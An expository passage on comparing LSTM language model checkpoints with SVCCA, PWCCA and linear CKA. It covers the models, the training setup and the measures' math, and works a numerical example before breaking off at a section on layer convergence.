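# Tracking LSTM language model training with SVCCA and other representational similarity measures

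## LSTM language models, their hidden states and their training checkpoints

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) is a statistical method for measuring how similar two neural network layers are. Between 2017 and 2021, a few researchers applied it and related measures to language models built from long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). They saved copies of a model during training, compared them with one another and with other networks, and tried to infer from the scores what the model had learned first. LSTMs were then a standard architecture for modelling text. Transformers have since replaced them almost everywhere, so the LSTM findings are now mainly of historical interest, but interpreting similarity scores is still a problem.

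### Predicting the next word

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text, given the words so far. After "these cats live in that", a good model of English gives "house" a fair probability and "of" almost none. An n-gram model, an older type, stores a table of how often short word sequences occur in a corpus and looks up what usually followed the last few words, so anything further back has no effect on its prediction. A recurrent network has no such fixed window. It processes the text one word at a time, applying the same function at each step to the new word and to that function's output from the previous step.

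Most of the LSTM evidence on how linguistic categories develop comes from one model, which Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, describe as a conventional two-layer LSTM. It turns the current word $x_t$ into a prediction of the next word $x_{t+1}$ in four steps:

$$h^e_t = \text{embedding}(x_t)$$
$$h^1_t, c^1_t = \text{LSTM}_1(h^e_t, h^1_{t-1}, c^1_{t-1})$$
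$$h^2_t, c^2_t = \text{LSTM}_2(h^1_t, h^2_{t-1}, c^2_{t-1})$$
$$x_{t+1} \sim \text{softmax}(h^2_t)$$

The superscripts number the layers. The embedding is a look-up table with one vector for each of the 20,000 words in the vocabulary. The first recurrent layer, h1, takes the current word's vector and its own previous output. The second recurrent layer, h2, does the same with the output of h1. The softmax converts h2 into a probability for each word in the vocabulary.

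Each recurrent layer also carries a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, which acts as its longer-term store. Saphra (2021), in *Training Dynamics of Neural Language Models*, sets out how the layer updates it. From the new input and the previous output, the layer computes three gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1: a forget gate $f_t$, an input gate $i_t$ and an output gate $o_t$. It also computes a candidate value $\tilde{c}_t$ from the same two inputs. Then, unit by unit,

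$$c_t = f_t \cdot c_{t-1} + i_t \cdot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \cdot \tanh(c_t).$$

The layer keeps the old cell value where the forget gate is close to 1 and erases it where the gate is close to 0. A value that enters the cell at the third word of a passage can therefore remain until the thirtieth.

### What a hidden state holds

The hidden state is the vector $h_t$ that a recurrent layer outputs at each word. Since $h_t$ depends on $h_{t-1}$, which depends on $h_{t-2}$, and so on, it summarises the whole text up to that point in a fixed number of units. A word's embedding doesn't depend on context, so any information that does must be in the recurrent layers. For example, "that" has the same embedding wherever it occurs, but its hidden state after "these cats live in" differs from its hidden state after "I know".

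The hidden state also encodes a prediction about the next word. The model is trained only to predict that word, without grammatical labels, so the fact that "that" is a determiner is useful only insofar as it makes a noun or an adjective more likely to follow. Saphra and Lopez therefore treat the hidden state at word $t$ as encoding a prediction about word $t+1$, whereas most earlier work had looked in it for information about word $t$.

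Subtracting one network's hidden state for a given word from another's does not show whether the two networks hold the same information, because their units do not correspond one to one. If we swap units 3 and 7 of h1 in a trained model, along with every weight that leads into or out of them, the model's predictions stay the same, but its hidden states differ from the original ones in two coordinates. There is no reason to expect two networks trained from different random weights to order their units the same way, and if the layers differ in size, the subtraction is undefined.

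Two networks can differ by more than the order of their units. For *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) trained two small networks on the same toy task from different random starting weights and plotted the most active units of each. The individual units looked unrelated, but weighted combinations of them revealed the same information in both networks, almost identical except for a change of sign. In a layer of an image classifier, keeping 100 well-chosen units gave lower accuracy than keeping the 20 most important combinations, so they infer that each combination draws on five or more units on average. One network might therefore represent the difference between nouns and verbs in a single unit while another spreads it over dozens.

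Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, give another reason to disregard such differences. A network usually applies a linear map to a layer's output before using it further, so two layers that differ only by a linear map can be equally useful to the rest of the network.

Raghu and colleagues run a network over a fixed set of inputs and record every unit's response to every input, rather than comparing single vectors. For a language model, this gives a matrix with one row per word of text and one column per unit, which is the layer's representation. Two networks that process the same text produce matrices with matching rows, even if their columns don't correspond. SVCCA and related measures use these shared rows to compare the matrices.

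### Loss, epochs and checkpoints

Training begins from random initialisation, where every weight is a small random number and the model's predictions are close to a uniform guess. At each position in the training text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the next word. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. A uniform guess over 20,000 words has a loss of 9.9. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss, so the same uniform guess has a perplexity of 20,000.

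Stochastic gradient descent computes how each weight affects the loss on a small batch of text, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of that move. Saphra and Lopez trained on lowercased English Wikipedia, a little over 227 million tokens (words or punctuation marks), in batches of 40 sequences of 35 tokens each. They trained for 50 epochs, or full passes through the text, each consisting of roughly 160,000 weight updates.

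They also held out some text for validation, and whenever the loss on it increased, they cut the learning rate to a quarter of its value. The loss typically drops just after a cut, because smaller steps let the weights settle at values that larger steps kept overshooting. The position of a bend in a similarity curve may therefore be due to the learning-rate schedule and not to anything about language. Saphra and Lopez mark the cuts with vertical lines in their plots for this or a similar reason.

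A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, here at the end of an epoch. Researchers study a checkpoint by fixing its weights, running it over a chosen text, and recording its hidden states. Saphra and Lopez compared hidden states on a test corpus of about 191,000 tokens from 100 Wikipedia articles. The articles came from the language model's training data. Saphra and Lopez note that this may raise the model's similarity to the separate networks they trained on labels from the same articles.

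The fifty checkpoints are widely spaced, and the earliest follows 227 million tokens of training. If a model learned nouns in its first ten million tokens and verbs in its next ten million, comparing epochs would not reveal the order. "Early in training" in this literature usually means the first few epochs, which is not early on a corpus this large. Raghu and colleagues and Morcos and colleagues trained their LSTMs on much smaller corpora, so an epoch in their work covers far fewer tokens, and epoch counts are not comparable across studies.

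### Local and document-wide structure

To find out which aspects of language a model acquires first, researchers need labels for those aspects. Saphra and Lopez illustrate theirs with a single sentence, which they place in a Wikipedia article about pets. Here are three of their label sets, with the abbreviations written out:

| Word | These | cats | live | in | that | house |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
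| Part of speech | determiner | noun | verb | adposition | determiner | noun |
| Semantic tag | near | concept | present event | relation | far | concept |
| Topic | pets | pets | pets | pets | pets | pets |

A word's part of speech (POS) is its grammatical category. It is a local property, because the word and a neighbour or two nearly always determine it. The workshop paper *Language Models Learn POS First* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018) gives the example of "report", which may be a noun or a verb depending on its neighbours. It contrasts such words, which belong to large open classes like nouns and verbs, with the small closed classes of pronouns and prepositions, where the word alone gives a clear signal. Semantic tags make somewhat finer distinctions. For example, "these" and "that" are both determiners, but "these" refers to something near and "that" to something far.

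Topic is a property of the whole document. In these studies, each word's topic label is the article it comes from, so every word in the article on trains is labeled "Trains". Words like "in" and "that" occur in all articles and don't help identify the topic. A model can represent the topic only by retaining information from content words such as "cats" over a long stretch of text.

Part of speech is a proxy for syntax, and the topic label is a proxy for subject matter. A string of correct part-of-speech tags does not show which noun is the subject of which verb. The topic label is narrower than the everyday idea of a topic, since an article on cats and an article on pets would belong to two unrelated classes. The order in which a model learns these labels is therefore evidence about syntax and subject matter only to the extent that the labels capture them.

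### Probes

When the LSTM studies began, the usual way to look for linguistic categories in a network was the probe, also known as a diagnostic classifier. The researcher freezes a trained model, runs it over text with labels, and stores the hidden state at each word. A small separate classifier then learns to predict the label from the hidden state alone. In the simplest version, which Saphra's thesis gives, the classifier is linear:

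$$\hat{y}_t = W h_t + b$$

The vector $\hat{y}_t$ holds a score for each possible label of word $t$. The classifier learns $W$ and $b$ while the language model's weights stay fixed. If the classifier labels new words accurately, researchers conclude that the hidden state encodes the category.

The standard form of probe at the time came from Belinkov, Durrani, Dalvi and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* They judged a translation system's internal representations by how well a classifier could use them for part-of-speech and morphological tagging (morphology is the inner structure of words, such as endings for number and tense). This let them compare the layers of a network, or systems that translate into different languages. Their classifier had one nonlinear layer, a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, followed by a softmax. Saphra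 and Lopez reused this classifier when they compared probes with SVCCA.

A probe needs labelled text, and its accuracy reflects how well a classifier can extract one chosen category from a network's representations. A similarity score compares two networks' entire representations and needs no labels for the comparison text, but a rise in the score does not by itself identify what the networks have come to share. To link the score to part of speech, researchers have to choose the second network carefully, for instance by training it on part-of-speech labels.

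### The questions and the studies

The early studies examined which layers settle first and which linguistic categories appear first. A layer has settled when its representation at a checkpoint closely resembles its representation at the end of training, so researchers need only the final model and its earlier checkpoints to tell which layers settle first. To tell which categories appear first, they also need labels or another network.

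Saphra and Lopez connect the order in which layers settle with what each layer encodes. They cite earlier work on fully trained models that found part of speech in the lower layers, nearer the input, and more contextual properties, such as semantic category or the part of speech of a word's syntactic parent, in the higher ones. If lower layers also settle first, a model would plausibly acquire part of speech before the more contextual categories, but this does not necessarily follow. A layer can stop changing before or after it becomes useful for a given category, and several categories can develop at different speeds inside one layer. The categories therefore need to be measured separately.

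Research on how networks change during training mostly used images, and few people were studying language models this way. Saphra's thesis gives a rough measure of the imbalance. Among the papers of ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, a search found 169 that cited computational linguistics venues and 541 that cited one computer vision conference.

Raghu and colleagues introduced SVCCA in 2017, in a paper mainly about image networks, with a single LSTM language model in the appendix. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues proposed a weighted version of the measure and applied it to LSTMs trained on the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 corpora. Saphra and Lopez presented a workshop paper in Brussels in November 2018 that compared a language model with networks trained to label part of speech and topic. Their longer paper, which added more label sets and a comparison against probes, appeared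 at the NAACL computational linguistics conference in 2019. Saphra reprinted it in a 2021 doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, along with two further studies of LSTM training that use other methods.

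## How SVCCA and related measures score two sets of hidden states

The LSTM studies reduce a pair of representations to one number, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect match. They mostly use SVCCA and a later variant, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA). Centered kernel alignment (CKA), an older measure proposed for comparing neural networks in 2019, is now a common alternative. All three measure how well weighted combinations of the units in one layer line up with weighted combinations of the units in the other. But they can give quite different numbers for the same two layers, mainly because they weight combinations that barely vary from word to word differently.

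### Two matrices over the same words

Let $A$ be the representation of a layer with $d_A$ units over $N$ words, and $B$ that of a layer with $d_B$ units over the same words. Column $j$ of each matrix holds unit $j$'s responses to all $N$ words. Google Research's blog post *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA* uses an example with 50 input images, where each unit has a vector of 50 numbers. On Saphra and Lopez's test corpus, each unit has a vector of about 191,000 numbers.

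A weighted combination of units, such as unit 3 minus half of unit 7, also has one value per word, so it is a vector of the same length, called a direction. Raghu and colleagues treat a layer as the set of all its directions, which is the subspace that the unit vectors span. Comparing two layers then means comparing two subspaces of the same $N$-dimensional space, even if the layers have different numbers of units.

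Before any comparison, the researcher centres the matrices by subtracting from each column its mean over the $N$ words. A unit that outputs 0.8 on average and a unit that outputs 0.1 on average can then match perfectly if they rise and fall together. With centred columns, three small matrices hold everything the scores need:

$$\Sigma_{AA} = \frac{A^\top A}{N-1}, \qquad \Sigma_{BB} = \frac{B^\top B}{N-1}, \qquad \Sigma_{AB} = \frac{A^\top B}{N-1}.$$

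The diagonal of $\Sigma_{AA}$ contains the variance of each unit of $A$, and the other entries contain the covariances between units of $A$. $\Sigma_{BB}$ contains the same quantities for $B$. The cross-covariance matrix $\Sigma_{AB}$ contains the covariance of every unit of $A$ with every unit of $B$.

### SVCCA step by step

SVCCA begins by cutting each representation down to its high-variance directions. The singular value decomposition (SVD) factors the centred matrix as

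$$A = U_A S_A V_A^\top.$$

The columns of $V_A$ are sets of weights over the units. They define directions that are uncorrelated with one another, ordered from the one that varies most over the words to the one that varies least. $S_A$ is a diagonal matrix of singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$, and the variance of direction $i$ is $s_i^2/(N-1)$. The columns of $U_A$ are the directions' values at each word, rescaled to length 1. SVCCA keeps the smallest number $k_A$ of directions such that

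$$\sum_{i=1}^{k_A} s_i^2 \;\ge\; 0.99 \sum_{i=1}^{d_A} s_i^2,$$

and does the same for $B$, which gives $k_B$. The truncated matrices $A'$ and $B'$ have $N$ rows and $k_A$ and $k_B$ columns.

Most authors, including Saphra and Lopez, describe SVCCA as keeping enough directions to hold 99% of the variance. The main text of Raghu and colleagues gives the same rule, but their appendix applies the 99% threshold to the sum of the singular values instead of the sum of their squares. Squaring gives large values more weight, so the appendix rule never keeps fewer directions and often keeps more. For example, if a layer has two directions whose singular values are in the ratio 3 to 0.1, the first holds 99.9% of the variance, so the variance rule drops the second. But the first holds only 96.8% of the sum of singular values, so the appendix rule keeps both. Two implementations of "SVCCA at 99%" can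 therefore return different scores for the same hidden states.

Next comes canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method from the 1930s. It finds the direction in $A'$ and the direction in $B'$ whose values over the words correlate most strongly:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,v} \; \frac{w^\top \Sigma_{A'B'}\, v}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_{A'A'}\, w}\;\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma_{B'B'}\, v}}.$$

Here $w$ holds the weights for $A'$, and $v$ holds the weights for $B'$. The maximum $\rho_1$ is the first canonical correlation. CCA then repeats the search among directions uncorrelated with those already found, which gives $\rho_2 \le \rho_1$, then $\rho_3$, and so on until the smaller representation has no directions left.

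Nobody has to run these searches one at a time. As Morcos and colleagues set out, the substitution $w = \Sigma_{A'A'}^{-1/2} u$, with the matching one for $v$, removes the denominator. In effect it whitens each representation, which means that it rescales and rotates the directions until they all have variance 1 and none correlates with another. The quantity to maximise becomes $u^\top M v$ over vectors of length 1, where

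$$M = \Sigma_{A'A'}^{-1/2}\; \Sigma_{A'B'}\; \Sigma_{B'B'}^{-1/2}.$$

The largest value of $u^\top M v$ over unit vectors $u$ and $v$ is the largest singular value of $M$. Each later singular value is the largest value possible when $u$ and $v$ must be orthogonal to the vectors already used. One more SVD, of $M$ itself, therefore gives all the canonical correlations, and $M$ has at most a few thousand rows.

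Since SVCCA has already run an SVD on each representation, it can whiten them by dropping the singular values in $S_A$ and $S_B$ and keeping the unit-length columns of $U_A$ and $U_B$. The canonical correlations are then the singular values of $U_{A'}^\top U_{B'}$, where $U_{A'}$ and $U_{B'}$ contain only the kept columns. They are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. A correlation of 1 means the subspaces share a line, and a correlation of 0 means a line in one is perpendicular to everything in the other.

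SVCCA reports the mean of the list:

$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \rho_i, \qquad c = \min(k_A, k_B).$$

Raghu and colleagues describe $c$ as the size of the smaller layer, but it has to count only the kept directions, since otherwise a layer that lost half its directions to truncation would score 0.5 against itself. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, write the formula with the number of kept directions, as do Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Saphra and Lopez treat the number of canonical pairs to compute as a hyperparameter. Because the correlations come in descending order, a mean over fewer pairs can only be equal or higher, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how many pairs it averages.

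Averaging the correlations also hides how they are distributed. A layer scores 0.5 if half its directions match another layer's perfectly and the rest don't correlate at all, or if every direction correlates at 0.5. In a training study, the first case suggests that part of the layer has already settled, and the second that all of it has partly settled.

### Why the score survives a change of units

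CCA gives the same canonical correlations when every hidden state in $A$ is multiplied by the same invertible matrix $M_A$. Every direction $A w$ of the old representation is also a direction of the new one, $A M_A$, with weights $M_A^{-1} w$, since $A M_A (M_A^{-1} w) = A w$. CCA therefore maximises over the same set of directions. Centring removes the effect of adding a constant to any unit, so CCA is invariant to every invertible affine map, meaning an invertible linear map plus a shift.

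This is why the method allows comparisons between networks with no common ordering of units. Reordering the units is an invertible linear map, and so is a rotation that spreads one unit's information over dozens of others. Two LSTMs trained from different random seeds can differ in both ways and still score 1, as long as each one's hidden states are an invertible linear function of the other's. The derivation also does not require $d_A = d_B$, so a researcher can compare a layer of a large language model with one from a small tagger or a different architecture.

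The invariance also fits the fact that a linear map need not make a layer less useful to the rest of the network. Kornblith and colleagues explain that if the hidden states become $A M_A$ and the next layer's weight matrix $W$ becomes $M_A^{-1} W$, the output does not change.

The same paper proves that when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, any score with this invariance returns the same value for every full-rank representation. With $N$ inputs, the units of every such representation span the entire $N$-dimensional space, so the score cannot distinguish between them.

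LSTM hidden states over 191,000 words are far from that extreme, but a milder version of the problem affects all finite samples. For two unrelated random representations, the expected mean of the squared canonical correlations is roughly the width of the wider layer divided by the number of words, $N$. With 200 units, that is 0.2 for 1,000 words and about 0.001 for 191,000 words. Consecutive hidden states share most of their history, so the effective number of observations is lower than the word count, but with 191,000 words it can be much lower and the chance score will still be small.

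### Why SVCCA truncates first

Whitening gives every direction variance 1, however little it varied before. A direction with little variance, most of it noise, then counts as much in the mean as the direction that varies most. Numerically, this makes CCA sensitive to small perturbations when a matrix's largest singular value is many times its smallest, as Kornblith and colleagues point out.

Raghu and colleagues had evidence that most directions in a trained layer are dispensable. In a fully connected layer of 512 units, in a network trained to classify small images, they projected the output onto the 25 leading directions that SVCCA found and got nearly the same accuracy as with the full layer, without any retraining. Their appendix illustrates what plain CCA misses with three imaginary subspaces:

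- $A$ has 50 dimensions.
- $B$ has 200 dimensions, of which 50 align perfectly with $A$ and 150 are noise.
- $C$ has 200 dimensions, of which 50 align perfectly with $A$ and 150 are useful but different.

CCA finds 50 correlations of 1 both between $A$ and $B$ and between $A$ and $C$. The 50 shared directions are the only important ones in $B$, but they make up only a quarter of the important ones in $C$. If the noise in $B$ has little variance, truncation removes it, leaving about 50 directions in $B$ and 200 in $C$.

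However, the SVCCA score is the same in both cases. The mean divides by the smaller number of directions, which is 50 both times, so $A$ scores 1 against both $B$ and $C$. Only the number of directions kept in the SVD step shows the difference. Truncation changes the score when both layers contain noise. For example, two 200-unit layers that share 50 directions perfectly, and whose other 150 are unrelated noise, would have a plain CCA mean of about 0.25. If truncation removes the noise from both, their SVCCA score is 1.

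Truncation makes SVCCA less invariant than CCA. A linear map can stretch a low-variance direction enough to bring it into the kept set, or shrink a high-variance direction enough to remove it. SVCCA is invariant to an invertible linear map only when the kept subspace stays the same. Rotating the units or multiplying the whole layer by one constant never changes that subspace. Raghu and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales each unit separately, left a layer in their image networks almost, but not perfectly, similar to the layer before it. They attributed the small loss of similarity to a change in which directions were kept at the 99% threshold.

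The number of directions SVCCA keeps can also change between checkpoints. If an early checkpoint concentrates its variance in 30 directions and a late one spreads it over 150, their SVCCA scores average over different numbers of correlations, which can cause part of the rise or fall in a training curve.

### Projection-weighted CCA

The 99% cut gives full weight to directions just inside it and none to those just outside. Morcos and colleagues objected that the plain mean treats all the surviving correlations as equally important. They compared layers partway through training with the same layers at the end and found that many canonical correlations kept changing after the network's performance had levelled off. They took the directions behind those correlations to be noise that the network does not need, and concluded that averaging all the correlations equally will typically understate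 how similar two layers are.

Their remedy is a weighted mean. Let $z_j$ be the column of activations for unit $j$ of $A$, and let $h_i$ be the $i$-th canonical direction of $A$, scaled to length 1 over the $N$ words. PWCCA gives the correlation $\rho_i$ a weight that depends on how much of the original activity lies along $h_i$:

$$\tilde\alpha_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d_A} |\langle h_i, z_j\rangle|, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\tilde\alpha_i}{\sum_{l} \tilde\alpha_l}, \qquad \text{PWCCA}(A,B) = \sum_{i=1}^{c} \alpha_i\, \rho_i.$$

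If many units vary a lot along a direction, that direction has large inner products with their columns, so its correlation gets more weight. Morcos and colleagues report one minus the weighted sum of correlations as a distance, so low values in their plots mean high similarity. Because numerical error can leave the $h_i$ slightly correlated, they re-orthogonalise these vectors before computing the weights.

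PWCCA computes its weights from $A$ alone, so $\text{PWCCA}(A,B)$ and $\text{PWCCA}(B,A)$ generally differ. When a checkpoint is compared with the final model, the choice of which one supplies the weights can change the similarity curve.

Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on synthetic data, where they knew how much structure the two representations shared. The first representation had 200 units. Of these, $k$ were signal units, with values at 2,000 data points drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the other $200-k$ were noise units, with smaller values drawn from a normal distribution with parameter 0.1. The second representation combined a random rotation of the same signal with fresh noise of the same kind, so the two shared only the signal, up to a rotation. The researchers varied $k$ from 20 to 199 and scored each pair three ways.

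The plain CCA mean fell steeply as the proportion of signal fell, even though the signal was still perfectly shared. PWCCA was, in their description, largely robust to the change. SVCCA came between the two, probably because the noise units are individually small but numerous. With 20 signal units and 180 noise units, the noise holds about 8% of the variance if the 0.1 is a standard deviation, and more if it is a variance, so a 99% variance cutoff has to keep most of the noise.

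The test shows that PWCCA behaves as its formula suggests when noise is smaller in scale than signal. It does not show that noise is smaller in LSTMs, and we could learn little from it about a layer whose useful information lies in low-variance directions. Morcos and colleagues defend the small noise by citing work on model compression, where removing small weights does little harm. They also considered using Bartlett's statistical test to estimate how many canonical correlations are significant and averaging only those, but decided against it because it requires heavy iterative computation.

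PWCCA is invariant to fewer transformations than CCA. The correlations $\rho_i$ do not change under an invertible linear map of either layer, and the weights do not change under such a map of $B$. But the weights do change when a linear map stretches some directions of $A$ more than others. They can even change under a pure rotation of $A$, because a sum of absolute values depends on how the activity divides among individual units. Reordering the units makes no difference, because the formula sums over all of them, though Klabunde and colleagues list PWCCA as sensitive to their order.

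Kornblith and colleagues found that PWCCA is closely related to linear regression. If we square both the inner products in its weights and the correlations, it becomes exactly the $R^2$ of a linear regression that predicts $A$ from $B$, which is the share of $A$'s variance that a linear function of $B$ can explain.

### Linear CKA

CKA starts from the rows of the matrices and not from the columns. For each pair of words, it takes the dot product of their two hidden states in $A$, which is large when the network represents the two words alike. All these dot products together form the $N \times N$ matrix $AA^\top$. The matrix $BB^\top$ holds the same information for the other network. Units do not appear in either matrix, only pairs of words, so the two are directly comparable. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between them when each is written out as one long vector:

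$$\text{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\langle \text{vec}(AA^\top),\, \text{vec}(BB^\top)\rangle}{\|AA^\top\|_F\,\|BB^\top\|_F} = \frac{\|B^\top A\|_F^2}{\|A^\top A\|_F\,\|B^\top B\|_F}.$$

The subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The two expressions are equal, but the right-hand one is more practical to compute. For the 191,000-word test corpus, $AA^\top$ would have more than 36 billion entries, while $B^\top A$ has only as many as there are pairs of units. In terms of the covariance matrices, the score is $\|\Sigma_{AB}\|_F^2$ divided by $\|\Sigma_{AA}\|_F \|\Sigma_{BB}\|_F$. Computing it requires neither an SVD nor whitening. Other versions replace the dot product with another similarity function, or kernel, between hidden states. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a Gaussian kernel, which gave similar results to the linear one in most of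 their experiments.

Its relation to CCA is clearest when both scores are written in terms of the directions from the SVD. Let $u_i$ be the $i$-th column of $U_A$ and $\lambda_i$ the square of its singular value, and let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same for $B$. Kornblith and colleagues show that the mean of the squared canonical correlations is

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2,$$

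where $c$ is the width of the smaller layer, while linear CKA is

$$\frac{\sum_i \sum_j \lambda_i\, \mu_j\, \langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}.$$

CCA and linear CKA both add up the squared overlaps between directions of $A$ and directions of $B$. CCA counts every overlap equally, while CKA multiplies each one by the variances of both directions. Adding a constant $\kappa$ to each variance before whitening gives direction $i$ a weight of $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \kappa)$. With $\kappa = 0$, every direction counts equally and the score is the CCA quantity, apart from a factor for the layers' widths. As $\kappa$ grows, the score continuously approaches linear CKA.

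CKA is therefore invariant to fewer transformations. Rotating or reordering the units leaves all dot products between hidden states unchanged, and if the whole layer is multiplied by one constant, the constant cancels between numerator and denominator. Stretching one direction but not another changes the dot products and so changes the score.

Kornblith and colleagues think a similarity score should be sensitive to the relative scale of different directions. They argue that scale affects training by gradient descent, which in the linear case learns first along the directions of greatest variance. They also find that networks trained from different seeds develop similar high-variance directions, which an invariant score cannot detect. The opposing argument is that the next layer's weights can undo any stretch. The disagreement is about what "the same representation" ought to mean, and Kornblith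 and colleagues concede that the problem is ill-defined, since it is unclear which aspects of a representation a score should capture. The case for full invariance is good for a trained model, where a linear reader can recover a small direction as easily as a large one, but scale plausibly matters more for questions about how training proceeds.

The table sets out which changes to a representation leave each score as it was.

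| Score | Reordering the units | Rotating the units | Multiplying the whole layer by one constant | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| SVCCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged only if the kept subspace is the same |
| PWCCA, map applied to $A$, which supplies the weights | unchanged | can change | unchanged | can change |
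| PWCCA, map applied to $B$ | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Linear CKA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | can change |

### One example, worked by hand

Take two layers with two units each. Call the units of $A$ $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the units of $B$ $b_1$ and $b_2$. Over some set of words, the covariance matrices are

$$\Sigma_{AA} = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{BB} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{AB} = \begin{pmatrix} 5.4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

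The units within each layer are uncorrelated, $a_1$ covaries only with $b_1$, and $a_2$ only with $b_2$. The units have standard deviations of 3 and 1 in $A$, and 2 and 1 in $B$.

For SVCCA, check the truncation first. In $A$, unit $a_1$ holds 90% of the variance and $a_2$ holds 10%. In $B$, the shares are 80% and 20%. A 99% cut keeps everything. Whitening divides each covariance by the two standard deviations involved, so $M$ is diagonal with entries

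$$\rho_1 = \frac{5.4}{3 \times 2} = 0.9, \qquad \rho_2 = \frac{0.2}{1 \times 1} = 0.2,$$

and the SVCCA score is their mean, $(0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55$.

For PWCCA, the canonical directions of $A$ are simply $a_1$ and $a_2$ scaled to length 1. The inner product of the scaled $a_1$ with the column for $a_1$ is proportional to its standard deviation, 3, and its inner product with $a_2$ is zero. For $a_2$ the corresponding figure is 1. The weights are therefore $3/4$ and $1/4$, and

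$$\text{PWCCA}(A,B) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.725.$$

With weights from $B$ instead, the standard deviations 2 and 1 give weights of $2/3$ and $1/3$ and a score of 0.67.

For linear CKA, the squared entries of $\Sigma_{AB}$ sum to $29.16 + 0.04 = 29.2$. The norms of the other two matrices are $\sqrt{81 + 1} \approx 9.06$ and $\sqrt{16 + 1} \approx 4.12$. So

$$\text{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{29.2}{9.06 \times 4.12} \approx 0.78.$$

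The same pair of layers scores 0.55 with SVCCA, 0.725 with PWCCA and 0.78 with CKA because the measures weight the same two correlations differently. SVCCA weights them equally. PWCCA weights them 3 to 1, the ratio of the standard deviations in $A$. CKA weights their squares 36 to 1, because the product of the variances is $9 \times 4$ for $a_1$ and $b_1$ and $1 \times 1$ for $a_2$ and $b_2$. The pair $a_2$ and $b_2$ therefore contributes only 0.04 of the 29.2 in CKA's numerator.

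CKA also compares how the two layers spread their variance across directions. If both correlations were 1, SVCCA and PWCCA would be 1, but CKA would be 0.99 because $A$ splits its variance 9 to 1 and $B$ splits it 4 to 1.

Each row below shows how a small change to the example affects each score, with everything else kept the same. The PWCCA weights come from $A$ in every row.

| Change | SVCCA | PWCCA | Linear CKA |
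|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.78 |
| Correlation of $a_2$ and $b_2$ falls to 0 | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.78 |
| Correlation of $a_2$ and $b_2$ rises to 1 | 0.95 | 0.925 | 0.81 |
| Unit $a_2$ multiplied by 3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Unit $a_2$ divided by 10 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Suppose $A$ is a language model at some checkpoint, $B$ is a network trained on part-of-speech labels, and the low-variance pair $a_2$ and $b_2$ is where both of them separate nouns from verbs. If the language model goes from not making that distinction to making it perfectly, SVCCA rises from 0.45 to 0.95, while CKA rises from 0.78 to 0.81, which would look flat on a plot over 50 epochs. If $a_2$ and $b_2$ are noise instead, CKA gives the more accurate picture, and the change in SVCCA is an artefact of counting noise as heavily as signal. Deciding which interpretation is right requires information beyond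 the hidden states, such as a probe or a test of how removing $a_2$ changes the model's predictions.

Rescaling $a_2$ does not change either correlation, so a plain CCA mean would be 0.55 in both of the last two rows. Multiplying $a_2$ by 3 gives it the same variance as $a_1$, so the PWCCA weights become equal and PWCCA drops to the SVCCA value. CKA also falls, because $A$ now has two large directions and only one of them correlates strongly with $B$.

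Dividing $a_2$ by 10 leaves it with 0.1% of the variance in $A$, so the variance rule drops it and SVCCA reports the single remaining correlation, 0.9. The singular values of $A$ are now in the ratio 3 to 0.1. The version of the rule in the appendix of Raghu and colleagues keeps both directions in this case, so SVCCA stays at 0.55. The gap of 0.35 comes entirely from whether the code squares the singular values before adding them.

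Real layers have hundreds of directions, so no single one moves the score this much, but the same effects add up across the many small ones. The choice of average can also change a finding about an LSTM. In a deeper model studied by Morcos and colleagues, the layers converged in a visibly different pattern under the plain mean. Kornblith and colleagues also report that SVCCA and PWCCA did much worse than CKA on benchmarks with image networks. To interpret a similarity curve, readers therefore need to know which score was used, the truncation rule, the number of words and, for PWCCA, the layer that supplied the weights.

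## Comparing each layer with its own final state

The simplest way to use these scores on a language model is to compare each layer at each checkpoint with the same layer at the end of training and plot one curve per layer. Layers whose curves rise earlier settled earlier. Three studies did this with LSTM language models between 2017 and 2019. Two found bottom-up convergence, in which layers nearer the input reach their final representation before layers nearer the output. The third used far more training text and found that its model's two recurrent layers settled in the opposite order.

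### The design

Let $H_\ell^{(t)}$ be the representation of layer $\ell$ at checkpoint $t$ over a fixed text, and let $T$ be the last checkpoint. The curve for the layer is

$$s_\ell(t) = \text{sim}\left(H_\ell^{(t)},\, H_\ell^{(T)}\right),$$

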